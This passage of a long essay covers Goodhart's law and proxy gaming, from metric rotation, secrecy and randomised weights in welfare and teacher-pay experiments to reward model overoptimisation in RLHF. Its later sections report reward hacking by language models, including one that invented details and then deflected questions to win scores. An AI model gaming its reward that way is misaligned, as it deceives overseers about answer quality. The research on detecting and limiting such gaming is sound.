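With v = 1, λ = 0.5 and c = 0.3, a list loses about 39 per cent of its worth each year, and the best interval is about 1.4 years. The list's current worth and the long-run average are then both about 0.5. If a replacement costs 1, the best interval rises to 3.4 years. If it costs more than v/λ, which is 2 here, the agency should never replace the list, because even a list kept for ever would yield less than the replacement cost.

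The agency won't know λ in advance, but moderate errors do little harm. If λ is 1, the best interval is 1.1 years, and an agency that sticks to 1.4 loses only 2 or 3 per cent of the achievable average. Very fast decay is more serious. At λ = 4 a list is worth only 0.25 over its whole life, less than the replacement cost of 0.3, so an agency that rotates on schedule does worse than one that never replaces its list.

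The decay may also be sudden. A list might stay accurate for years and then fail within weeks after somebody posts it online. In that case, the agency would do better to replace the list at a warning sign than on a fixed schedule. Rotation depends on monitoring even when the decay is smooth, because the rule requires the agency to know how well its current list works, and it can learn that only from an audit measure such as the spending diaries.

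Replacing the list also helps less if families can predict the next one. If fridges and motorcycles come off the list, families will guess that televisions and bicycles are next. Suppose that each new list decays twice as fast as the one before it because families have had practice. The first four lists are then worth 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 over their lifetimes, so the fourth is worth less than the 0.3 it costs.

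Good proxies may also run out. A household owns a limited number of things that reveal its income and that an interviewer can check in half an hour. If the agency has four usable lists for a programme that will run for 12 years, it should keep each for three years instead of 1.4. By the end of that time, each list will have fallen to 22 per cent of its original usefulness. Some retired items may become useful again, since families have no reason to hide a motorcycle that no longer counts, but families may also remember to hide it if it returns to the list.

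### Hiding what counts

An operator can also keep a proxy useful for longer by not disclosing exactly what it includes. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares testing students to deterring drivers from speeding, and argues that whether a school system should announce a test's content depends on how much effort learning takes.

Suppose an exam covers ten of the 100 topics in a syllabus, and each correct answer is worth 10 to a pupil. If pupils don't know which ten topics will come up, learning any one topic is worth 1 on average. A pupil whose effort per topic is 0.5, measured in the same units, learns all 100, while a pupil whose effort per topic is 3 learns none. If the school announces the ten topics, learning each of them is worth 10, and both pupils learn only those ten. Because secrecy makes the first pupil learn much more and the second learn less,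 Lazear recommends announcing the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard and giving abler ones a vaguer standard.

The school can also take a middle course by announcing a shortlist of 30 topics that includes the ten. Learning each topic on it is then worth about 3.3, so the struggling pupil learns 30 topics instead of ten. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) similarly shows that a police force trying to minimise crime may do best with random bursts of especially heavy surveillance. Thin surveillance everywhere may deter nobody, whereas a crackdown deters at least the people it covers.

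Pupils who respond to uncertainty by studying more are doing what the school wants. When people game the metric instead, secrecy helps only by making gaming harder. If ten of 30 possessions count towards the welfare score and families don't know which, a family must hide all 30 to be sure of the full benefit. That will put off a family with nowhere to keep them, but not one with a relative who can store them.

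Manheim warns that metrics tend not to stay secret, because people can infer what the operator measures from who receives the rewards. Managers may also leak a metric if the operator judges them on the same results. Manheim therefore advises changing a secret metric after one use. Even then, he notes, pupils who know what types of question usually come up in exams have an unfair advantage. People who don't understand the goal will also find a secret metric arbitrary and won't respond to it at all.

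Keeping the proxies secret and rotating them works better than doing either alone. If the operator publishes each new list, families know what to hide next, while a secret list that never changes is useful only until they work it out. Secrecy alone may be enough if the operator makes each decision only once, or can collect the data without people noticing. Public bodies also face legal limits on what they may keep secret.

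### Random weights and measures chosen afterwards

Sometimes the operator can publish the measures but keep people uncertain about how much each one will count. The idea dates back at least to 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this is worth doing. Their model has two tasks, and only the agent knows which he finds easier. The operator wants effort on both. Before the agent starts work, the operator commits to choosing at random between two pay formulas, each weighted towards a different task.

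Imagine a tutor who has ten hours a week to teach reading and maths. An hour of maths raises her pupils' marks by 1.1 points, and an hour of reading raises them by 1. If the school pays £5 a point in either subject, she teaches only maths and earns £55. Suppose the school instead tosses a coin at the end of the week and pays £10 a point in the winning subject and nothing for the other. If she teaches only maths, she now earns either £110 or nothing. If she divides her time equally, she earns either £55 or £50. This is only £2.50 less on average, and most people would accept that to avoid the risk of a week without pay.

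The scheme works because the tutor dislikes risk and has only a slight advantage in maths. If an hour of maths were worth 2 points, dividing her time would cost her £25 a week on average, and she might prefer to gamble. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract always beats a random one if the operator knows the agent's preferences, if the agent is not risk-averse enough, or if the operator doesn't gain enough from balanced effort. They also show that randomisation beats every transparent scheme of the simple linear kind they study when the agent's private preference between the tasks is small, or when the agent is very risk-averse and the operator can measure performance precisely. The main drawback is that workers want higher pay for taking the risk.

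In the model, both tasks are real work. But if people can fake both measures, the sensible way to hedge is to fake both, so random weights won't help much. In a similar point about diversification, or using more measures, Manheim notes that testing pupils in extra subjects does nothing about cheating if they can cheat on every test.

Diversifying the metrics is more useful against neglect of unmeasured goals. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art do not count. According to Manheim, even a crude measure of the missing subjects can reduce the pressure to drop them. This is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which an optimiser sacrifices whatever the proxy omits. However, the operator must work out how people could game each additional measure, and a complicated score may leave honest people unsure what to aim for.

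Manheim also suggests that the operator could choose the weights or discard some measures after people have acted. If hospitals have obviously manipulated their waiting times, for example, the ministry could give waiting times little weight that year. But people then get feedback later, the process may seem unfair, and whoever chooses the weights can favour friends. Manheim recommends giving the choice to somebody not directly involved. A random draw removes the favouritism but may still seem unfair. It can also serve as an experiment if the operator gives different groups different weights and compares the results.

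An operator with several sound measures and no prospect of finding new ones may do better to weight them randomly than to rotate them. The operator can redraw the weights every year without using up the measures, and knowing last year's weights doesn't help anyone predict this year's.

### Relying less on the proxy

Finally, Manheim suggests limiting maximisation by rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for every extra point. A salesperson with a fixed bonus for reaching a quota has less reason to steal a colleague's customers once she has reached it. But a limit can become a target too. Manheim cites an observation that after regulators capped crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. The welfare agency's 60-point threshold limits the reward in the same way, and families still game it.

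In their later paper *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik argue that an operator should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than statistical analysis would justify. A smaller weight makes gaming less rewarding, so the data become more accurate.

Suppose that the welfare agency drops its threshold and adjusts each grant to the household's estimated need. As in the earlier gaming example, the score is M = G + s·g + noise, where G is need, g is gaming ability and the noise has variance 0.25. A household's grant differs from the average by b·M. Households game more when each point adds more to the grant, so let s = 2b. The average squared error of grants relative to need is then (1 − b)² + b²(4b² + 0.25).

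| Policy | Weight on the score (b) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Same grant for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best weight before anyone games | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Same weight after families respond | 0.80 | 1.84 |
| Weight that repeated retraining settles on | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Best weight the agency can commit to | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A weight of 0.80 is ideal in the first year. Once families respond, it does more harm than ignoring the score and giving everyone the same grant. The agency does best by committing to a weight of 0.40.

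That commitment is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.40, families game less, so the scores look more trustworthy, and a statistician who analyses them will recommend a weight of 0.53. If the agency takes this advice, gaming increases again. The benefit of staying at 0.40 is fairly small in this example, because the error is only about 5 per cent lower than the error retraining reaches.

Retraining means fitting the weight again each year to the latest data. The agency starts at 0.80, finds that the score now predicts need poorly, and cuts the weight to 0.26. Families then game much less, so refitting to the next year's data raises it to 0.66. The following weights are 0.34, 0.59 and 0.38, and the swings shrink until the weight settles at 0.47. Retraining requires a fresh measure of need each year, since otherwise the agency has nothing to fit the score to.

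Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this process in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, as the weight of 0.47 is. A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest error, which in the example occurs at 0.40. They show that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if, roughly, people do not react too strongly to each revision. The formal condition is ε < γ/L. Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the least curvature of the loss (the model's measure of error), and L is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

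In the welfare example, the weight does not settle with retraining if families respond more strongly, with s = 3b instead of 2b. It ends up alternating between about 0.55 and 0.25, so a family with the same possessions receives noticeably different grants from one year to the next. An agency could avoid this by moving the weight only part of the way towards the new estimate each time.

Even when retraining converges, new weights can't restore the information that gaming has removed from the score, so the error settles at 0.53, compared with 0.20 before anyone gamed it. A new list that was just as accurate at the start could bring the error back to 0.20, but only until families learnt it. Retraining is therefore the better choice unless a new list is cheap and takes families years to work out, in which case rotation is better.

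## Experiments with people who know they are being scored

Whether an operator should retrain a rule, replace it or leave it alone depends on how strongly people respond to it. The models assume a figure for this response, but experiments can measure it. Researchers attach a payment or a decision to a proxy for a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the remaining participants. Other changes during the experiment, such as the spread of mobile phones, affect both groups alike.

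### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia's government runs a scheme much like the fictional welfare agency's. Every three or four years its interviewers visit about 25 million households, and officials predict each household's income from its housing and possessions. The formula is secret, although the questions are public. For a household that fully understood it, the formula would work like a consumption tax of about 15 per cent.

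In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment they built into the 2015 round. Interviewers in a randomly chosen set of the 34 provinces asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and those in the other provinces asked how many rooms its home had. A second random draw gave each province a question about either active SIM cards or modern toilets. The answers to these new questions did not affect anyone's benefits, but only a few officials in Jakarta knew that. Families also had reason to expect the questions again, since 26 of the 29 questions about possessions in the 2011 census had reappeared in 2015.

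About six months later, interviewers for a separate national survey asked about 291,000 households what they owned. About 11 per cent reported a flat-screen television. In provinces where the census had included the television question, the figure was 1.7 percentage points lower, or about 15 per cent. A year later, the difference had shrunk to 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero.

Families might have put off buying televisions or hidden the ones they had. To find out which, Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from a market research firm whose retailers sell 85 to 90 per cent of the country's large flat screens. Sales would have had to drop by 61 per cent for the number of televisions in homes to fall by 15 per cent in half a year. The best estimate is that sales rose by about 5 per cent, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 4 per cent. At least 96 per cent of the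 apparent decline was therefore misreporting.

The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported. Interviewers usually walk through the house, so they can count the rooms and see the toilet, but a family can hide a television. By the researchers' calculation, denying a television could also raise a household's chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. SIM cards are easy to hide too, but the average household had about two, so owning one was little sign of wealth. Banerjee and colleagues call this explanation speculative. The survey covered 291,000 households, but only 34 provinces were randomised, so the television result is less certain than the sample size suggests. Without the extra control variables that the researchers added, the result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing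 four questions at once.

The result is fairly reassuring about capture. People lied about their possessions for a while, but they didn't go without them, so the experiment gives little support to Campbell's worry that a measure distorts the lives of the people it covers. However, it can't show how much worse the government became at finding poor families, because the new answers never entered the formula. It also didn't measure lying in the census itself, because the census in the comparison provinces had no television question.

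The result is more worrying for monitoring, because people hid their televisions even from a survey that had no connection with benefits and that the government uses to calculate poverty rates. The fictional agency's spending diaries, unlike shop records, could be inaccurate in the same way, since a family that has hidden its motorcycle from one interviewer may well hide it from the next.

### Paying people to use their phones like the rich

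Lenders in Kenya decide who gets a small loan by analysing how applicants use their phones, and borrowers try to work out what the lenders reward. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, imitated these lenders with an app they gave to 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls made in the evening. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to their predicted income, intelligence or overall phone activity.

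The researchers first needed to know how hard each feature was to fake. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed how they used their phones when their pay did not depend on it. In other weeks the app offered randomly chosen participants a random payment for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent.

Suppose that each text someone sends beyond her usual weekly number is a little more trouble than the last. If the total trouble of sending Δ extra texts is ½cΔ², the next one adds cΔ. When each text earns her β, she keeps going until cΔ = β, so she sends Δ = β/c extra. The researchers chose β and observed Δ, so they could calculate c, which measures how hard the feature is to manipulate. An additional cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an additional cent per person called during working hours raised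 the number of people they called by only half a person. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th, and this kind of difference makes a score less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model.

The researchers then built two rules for predicting income. The ordinary rule gives each feature the weight that best fits behaviour when nobody is gaming, while the "strategy-robust" rule uses the weight that will fit best after people have responded to the rule. To calculate the strategy-robust weights, the researchers replaced a person's normal behaviour x with x + β/c, where β is now the weight that the rule puts on the feature. A feature with a low c will change a lot, and by different amounts for different people, so it usually gets less weight.

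| Phone behaviour | Cost of manipulation (c) | Ordinary weight (cents) | Strategy-robust weight (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The number of texts sent has a negative weight because people with high incomes sent fewer texts. It is also the easiest feature in the table to change, and the robust rule cuts its weight by 73 per cent. The rule cuts the weight on calls, which are much harder to change, by only 13 per cent.

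In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some saw the exact formula and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. Others learned only what the app was predicting. Across all three outcomes, the ordinary rule had a typical error of $4.00 when hidden and $4.93 when disclosed. The robust rule's error when disclosed was $4.31. Disclosing the ordinary rule therefore increased the error by 23 per cent, whereas switching to the robust rule and disclosing that increased it by only 8 per cent. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper, puts the second figure at 9.3 per cent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. In this experiment, the robust rule did no worse than the ordinary one when both were hidden.

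For income alone, the gap between the two disclosed rules was smaller, $3.87 against $3.66, and is based on only 91 and 74 weekly observations. Phone use was also a poor proxy for income to begin with. A three-feature rule explained 62 per cent of the variation in phone activity, but less than 2 per cent in income and less than half a per cent in intelligence. The experiment is good evidence that a rule can account for gaming, but it can't show that doing so makes a poor proxy a good one.

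The experiment also tested keeping the formula secret. People who were told only that the app was looking for high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts. Both changes were in the wrong direction for looking like a high earner, but they were too noisy to distinguish from zero. People who saw the formula moved roughly in the direction it rewarded. Secrecy seems to have worked, though each challenge lasted only six days. The researchers never gave anyone a challenge with a hidden formula after showing them a formula for the same outcome, so we can't tell from the experiment what people would do if an operator published a rule and later made it secret.

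### Choosing a replacement that is hard to fake

An agency that wants to replace its list can use the same method to choose the new one. In the Kenyan data, for example, the number of calls received was more than twice as costly to manipulate as the number of calls made. Choosing features by how well they predict income today can do harm, because the best predictor may also be the easiest to fake.

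Few agencies can spend months paying people to manipulate their answers, but they may be able to use a survey instead. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses implied costs of manipulation that were too low overall but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, they also built a robust rule from the answers to hypothetical survey questions. They estimate that if this rule were disclosed, its error in predicting income would be $3.64, compared with $3.88 for an ordinary rule and $3.59 for a robust rule built from the experiment. The survey would thus provide about four-fifths of the experiment's reduction in error. They expected neither robust rule to help much in predicting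 intelligence. These are predictions from the researchers' model, and nobody has yet paid participants under the survey-based rule.

The Kenyan team didn't test retraining on real people but simulated it, with numbers chosen to show how badly it can go. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to build it and about 4,200 once people had responded. Retraining on the new data cut the error to about 1,500, but the next round raised it back to about 4,200, and it was still swinging after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

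In the rounds reported, each new rule's error in fitting the latest data never rose above 2, so an operator who monitored only that error would have noticed nothing wrong. The important measure is how well the rule predicts once people know about it.

### Paying teachers for test scores

Texarkana's contractors taught the answers to the test, but Campbell had no comparison group and could not say how much of the apparent gain was real. *Teacher Incentives*, by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, analyses a randomised trial in Kenyan primary schools that makes this measurement possible. Of the 100 rural schools in the trial, 50 were chosen at random to join a programme that rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam scores (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2012, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*).

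Pupils in those schools did better on the exams that counted towards the rewards but no better on other exams. Teachers did not come to work more often or set more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. *Teacher Incentives*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, adds that teachers did not change how they taught and that the gains disappeared once the programme ended. Test gains often fade after a programme stops, so the fading alone proves little. The lack of gains on the other exams is stronger evidence, because those exams served as an audit measure while the rewards were in place.

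A school can raise its average score by keeping weak pupils away on exam day. The programme's designers had anticipated this, so their formula penalised teachers for every absent pupil. The penalty led more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exam, but it did not change the dropout rate.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, reports a very different result from a trial in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 of the schools could earn bonuses, either individually or as a school, based on improvements in their pupils' scores. The other 100 schools served as a comparison. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.17 ahead in language. The maths gain would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 61st percentile. Pupils in the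 bonus schools were also 0.11 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.18 ahead in social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses.

The design of the tests may explain part of the difference. The Indian tests included unfamiliar types of questions to check whether pupils understood the material, and pupils in the bonus schools improved on those as well as on the routine ones. Teachers would find it hard to prepare pupils for unfamiliar questions without teaching them the subject, so this proxy is closer to what John and colleagues call an index signal, which agents can't raise without also improving on the goal.

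Another possible reason is that the tasks helped each other. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a bonus does damage when work on one task makes work on the others harder. But a child who learns to read can also read the social studies textbook, so a bonus for language can raise marks in a subject the bonus doesn't cover. The extra effort that Kenyan teachers spent on exam technique would have done little to raise scores on other tests.

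The two trials also differed in their reward formulas, their pupils and how much room teachers had to improve, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. They do rule out the strictest reading of Strathern's sentence, because test scores became a target in both places and the gains failed to appear on other measures only in Kenya. Those other measures were not quite equivalent, though. The Kenyan study used other exams, while the Indian gains in science and social studies show that teachers did not sacrifice those subjects but don't show that the maths marks were accurate.

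### When people forget the goal

The teachers and phone users presumably knew that the score was a stand-in. Accounting researchers have studied what they call surrogation, in which people lose sight of this. A bank manager whose branch measures customer satisfaction with a survey may start by wanting satisfied customers and end by wanting good survey results, without noticing the change or intending to cheat.

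*Lost in Translation* (2012), by Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, reports laboratory experiments in which participants acted as managers carrying out a strategy. Participants paid on a single measure were more inclined to treat it as if it were the strategy, a tendency called surrogation, than those paid on several measures of the same strategy. In later experiments, the same researchers found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

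Using several measures may help because they can disagree. If survey results rise while repeat business falls, the manager has to ask what both are meant to indicate. In the theory of diversification, additional measures help in a different way, by making it harder to profit from neglecting something. The benefit from disagreement doesn't require each measure to be hard to fake, but it does require the people involved to care about the goal at least somewhat. A family that hides its television from the Indonesian census already knows that the television is only an indicator of wealth, so more questions would not change its mind.

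Rotating measures might reduce surrogation, because a measure that changes every two years is hard to mistake for the goal. It could also convince staff that the goal is whatever head office is counting this year. The experiments by Choi and his colleagues don't settle the question, because they compared one measure with several used at the same time and didn't test a succession of measures. Laboratory participants also work with a measure for only an hour or so, while real managers have years to lose sight of its purpose.

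### Slow learning, organised gaming and rotation

Because these trials assign people at random, they are the best evidence that attaching rewards to a proxy changes behaviour, and they measure by how much. But the trials are short, so the Kenyan researchers tried to compensate by holding focus groups to find the most effective ways of manipulating each feature, then discussing such methods with every participant at the start. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers to find the holes in a computer system.

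Nobody in the trial had as much to gain as a fraudster whom Björkegren and colleagues describe, citing a news report. He spent several months studying how a phone-based lender approved loans, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. A week-long challenge worth at most about $10 would not attract someone like him, and the average result for ordinary participants would be a poor guide to the damage he could do.

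Organised gaming also spoils a trial's comparison between people who have seen the formula and people who haven't. If those who have seen it post it online, the others will start to game it too. The two groups then look more alike, and the measured effect of disclosure is too small. Björkegren and colleagues point out that for the most important decisions, a formula revealed to some people can leak to the whole market, and that the disclosure can't then be undone.

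None of these trials randomised whether metrics were rotated. The Indonesian experiment comes closest because it added a question to a list, which is one of the two steps in replacing a question. It shows that families can react to a new item within about six months. They may also stop reacting, since the effect had gone by March 2017. That may have been because the final list of beneficiaries came into use early that year, so families had little to gain from hiding a television until the next census. If so, they would start lying again at that census.

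The same design could test rotation directly. The government could keep the television question in half the provinces, replace it in the others, and use the answers to choose families in both. It could then compare how poor the chosen families were, using a measure that doesn't rely on what they tell interviewers. A single replacement would show only whether a new question works better than an old one. To learn whether the benefit shrinks as families get used to replacements, the government would have to change the list at least twice, which would take most of a decade with a census every three or four years.

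## Learning systems: replaced reward models and retired benchmarks

A software developer can replace a proxy several times in a weekend, far faster than a government can revise a census. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi trained a language model against four successive reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), and each full run took about 35 hours on a single processor.

Such experiments are also easier to interpret than trials with people, because a training program has no motives and keeps whatever changes raise the score. A family that hides its television, by contrast, may be greedy, desperate or wary of officials. The experimenter can also set the true goal in advance and measure it exactly.

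The RLHF in the title stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives any answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The goal is answers that people prefer, and the proxy is the reward model's score. Capture here means that training continues to raise the score after the answers have stopped improving, which researchers call "overoptimisation".

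### The gold score rises, then falls

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true goal. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

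The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and his colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score follows

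R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the program picks the best of about 1,400 answers. If it picks the best of 60,000, the gold score drops to about 1.16. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

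Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, follows a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons were less prone to overoptimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. A penalty for moving too far from the original answers worked no better than stopping the training early.

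Gao and colleagues relate these results to Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. Noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but ordinary noise can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They think their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves might not hold for models that could.

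Optimising a proxy does not always make the true reward fall, however. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which a program has to find its way to a corner. The true reward finished below the highest level it had reached during optimisation in only 19.3 per cent of 30,400 combinations of worlds and proxies. That figure depends on how the researchers generated their proxies, by mixing the true reward with a random one, so it is weak evidence of how often proxies fail elsewhere.

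Their geometric explanation treats all possible behaviours as points inside a solid with flat faces. Training moves in the direction that increases the proxy until it reaches a face, then continues along that face. If the angle between the proxy and goal directions is less than 90 degrees, training also improves the goal until it reaches the face. Moving along the face may not improve the goal, because the face changes the direction of travel.

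This picture implies that an operator who is confident that the angle is at most 30 degrees should stop training once the proxy gains less per unit of movement than half (the sine of 30 degrees) of the fastest rate possible in open space. Beyond that point, results would begin to worsen on some goal consistent with what the operator knows. The rule prevented a drop in every run, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the world. It loses this much because it guards against the worst possible goal, and training could usually continue for longer without harming the real one. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator underestimates the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgements of the true reward, so even a rule that avoids replacing the proxy may need an audit measure.

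### Replacing the reward model

Gao and his colleagues also worked out what should happen if the developer replaces the reward model during training. They assumed that each new reward model is as good as the first was at the start, and that the distances covered in each round add up. If k reward models each cover an equal share of a total distance d, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

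The replacements therefore add βd log k to the gold score. If α = 1 and β = 0.3, again invented values, the gold score with a single reward model rises to a peak of about 3.1 and falls back to zero at a distance of 28. The table shows the gold score at that distance with more reward models.

| Reward models used | Final gold score | Gain from the latest addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
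| 3 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 2.4 |

Replacing the reward model helps a great deal here, though each further replacement helps less. It repairs only the losses in the β term, not those caused by ordinary noise. Gao and his colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short, but left testing this to others.

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues is the closest to such a test. In each round, the latest version of the language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons, always from the same starting point, and then trained the language model against it. They ran four rounds and repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

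With only the first reward model, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its original answers. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at the same distances, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version.

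Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons was still much better than keeping the first reward model, even though the amount of data was the same, so fresh comparisons seem to help even without adding data. Part of the advantage of using all the comparisons probably comes from having four times as much data. None of the variants collected all of that data from the original language model, which would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of fresher data.

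More data of the same kind helps only slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model training as choosing the best of many answers using M comparisons, with K as the limit on how far the language model may move. If the quality of answers has standard deviation σ and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question, the gain can't exceed

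σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Either limit can be the one that caps the gain. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many raise that ceiling to only 4.7. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training risks overoptimisation and can't raise the ceiling. In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. The comparisons all came from one fixed language model, so the result doesn't cover fresh data from a model that has since learnt new behaviour. It does suggest how to set the interval between replacements. An operator can measure how far the language model has moved and replace the reward model when that distance reaches what the comparisons can support, whereas a welfare agency has no such measure to go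 by.

### Resetting the agent as well as the proxy

Wolf and his colleagues usually discarded the trained language model at the end of each round and started again from the original. When they kept it and replaced only the reward model, the results were much worse. The language model overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the old and new versions of the language model worked better but could not fix the worst cases.

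This is Campbell's worry in a new setting, since the language model kept the habits it had learned under the old measure. A developer can remove those habits by restoring an earlier copy of the model, but a welfare agency can't make families forget how to hide a motorcycle. The best results in this experiment therefore overstate how well rotation would work with people. The runs that kept the trained model may be a fairer comparison, although some of their trouble was specific to software. Long training had left the model's answers with too little variety for it to explore alternatives.

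Another reason for caution is that the gold model's judgments were correct in every round, came at almost no cost, and could not be manipulated. Human judges get tired, and a language model may learn to write answers that fool them. The language model in the experiment was also small by recent standards, with 410 million parameters.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining a reward model may even make things worse, because the language model writes the data from which the next reward model learns. If the language model finds a flaw in the reward model, it produces many answers that exploit it, and retraining on them may reinforce the error if the reward model is too simple to represent the true goal. A language model that anticipated lower scores for such answers from the next reward model would avoid them,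 but ordinary training ignores how answers affect the next reward model. They add a penalty that accounts for this effect, and report that it prevented collapse in simple simulations and in a language model with a billion parameters.

Their result is broadly compatible with Wolf's, because keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the language model both limit how much exploits from one round can shape the next reward model. But it means that an operator who retrains on the system's recent output can't count on the improvement that Wolf and his colleagues found. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that systems which generate their own reward signals often fail without fresh human preferences, and that the language model and its evaluator may settle on a subtler form of the same exploitation.

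### Patches and audits during training

An operator can also patch the proxy while training continues. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically reads samples of the answers generated during training and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. Another model then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone raised the reward model's score throughout, but results on outside tests eventually declined. With the penalties, training could run longer and ended with better results on those tests.

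John and colleagues would call this elaboration, because the list of penalties supplements the old proxy. One advantage over full replacement is that the operator learns what went wrong. Baldo and colleagues later retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, and the penalties still helped. Evidently, even replacing a proxy with one built to avoid known tricks did not remove the need to keep looking for new tricks.

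*Chasing the Tail* (2025) found a similar delay with written marking schemes. Models trained in health and finance against a first draft of the scheme improved quickly and then got rapidly worse. When the researchers revised the scheme several times, using pairs of varied and very good answers, the decline still occurred, but not until late in training.

New reward models may also have new weaknesses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the language model learnt to invent specific details under one reward model and to deflect the question under another. Both reward models gave higher scores for something they couldn't verify. An operator who had replaced the first with the second would have seen the invented details disappear and might have concluded that the replacement had worked, even though the language model was now deflecting questions.

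The same experiments compared frequent mild audits of the answers with rare severe ones, holding the expected fine constant. To use illustrative numbers, fining the language model 2 points in half of all cases or 100 points in one case in a hundred gives an expected fine of 1 point. The frequent mild audits improved the quality of the answers, as rated by a separate judge, while the rare severe ones hardly changed it. One possible reason is that a language model learns only from the fines it receives, whereas a person can be deterred by someone else's fine. So the result doesn't refute the theory that occasional police crackdowns can work. Two generic remedies, penalizing long answers and averaging reward models from different families, made quality worse than no audit.

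Fines create an incentive for the language model to do well on audits, so audits that carry them are no longer strictly an audit measure. This is why the separate judge was necessary.

### Fifteen versions in production

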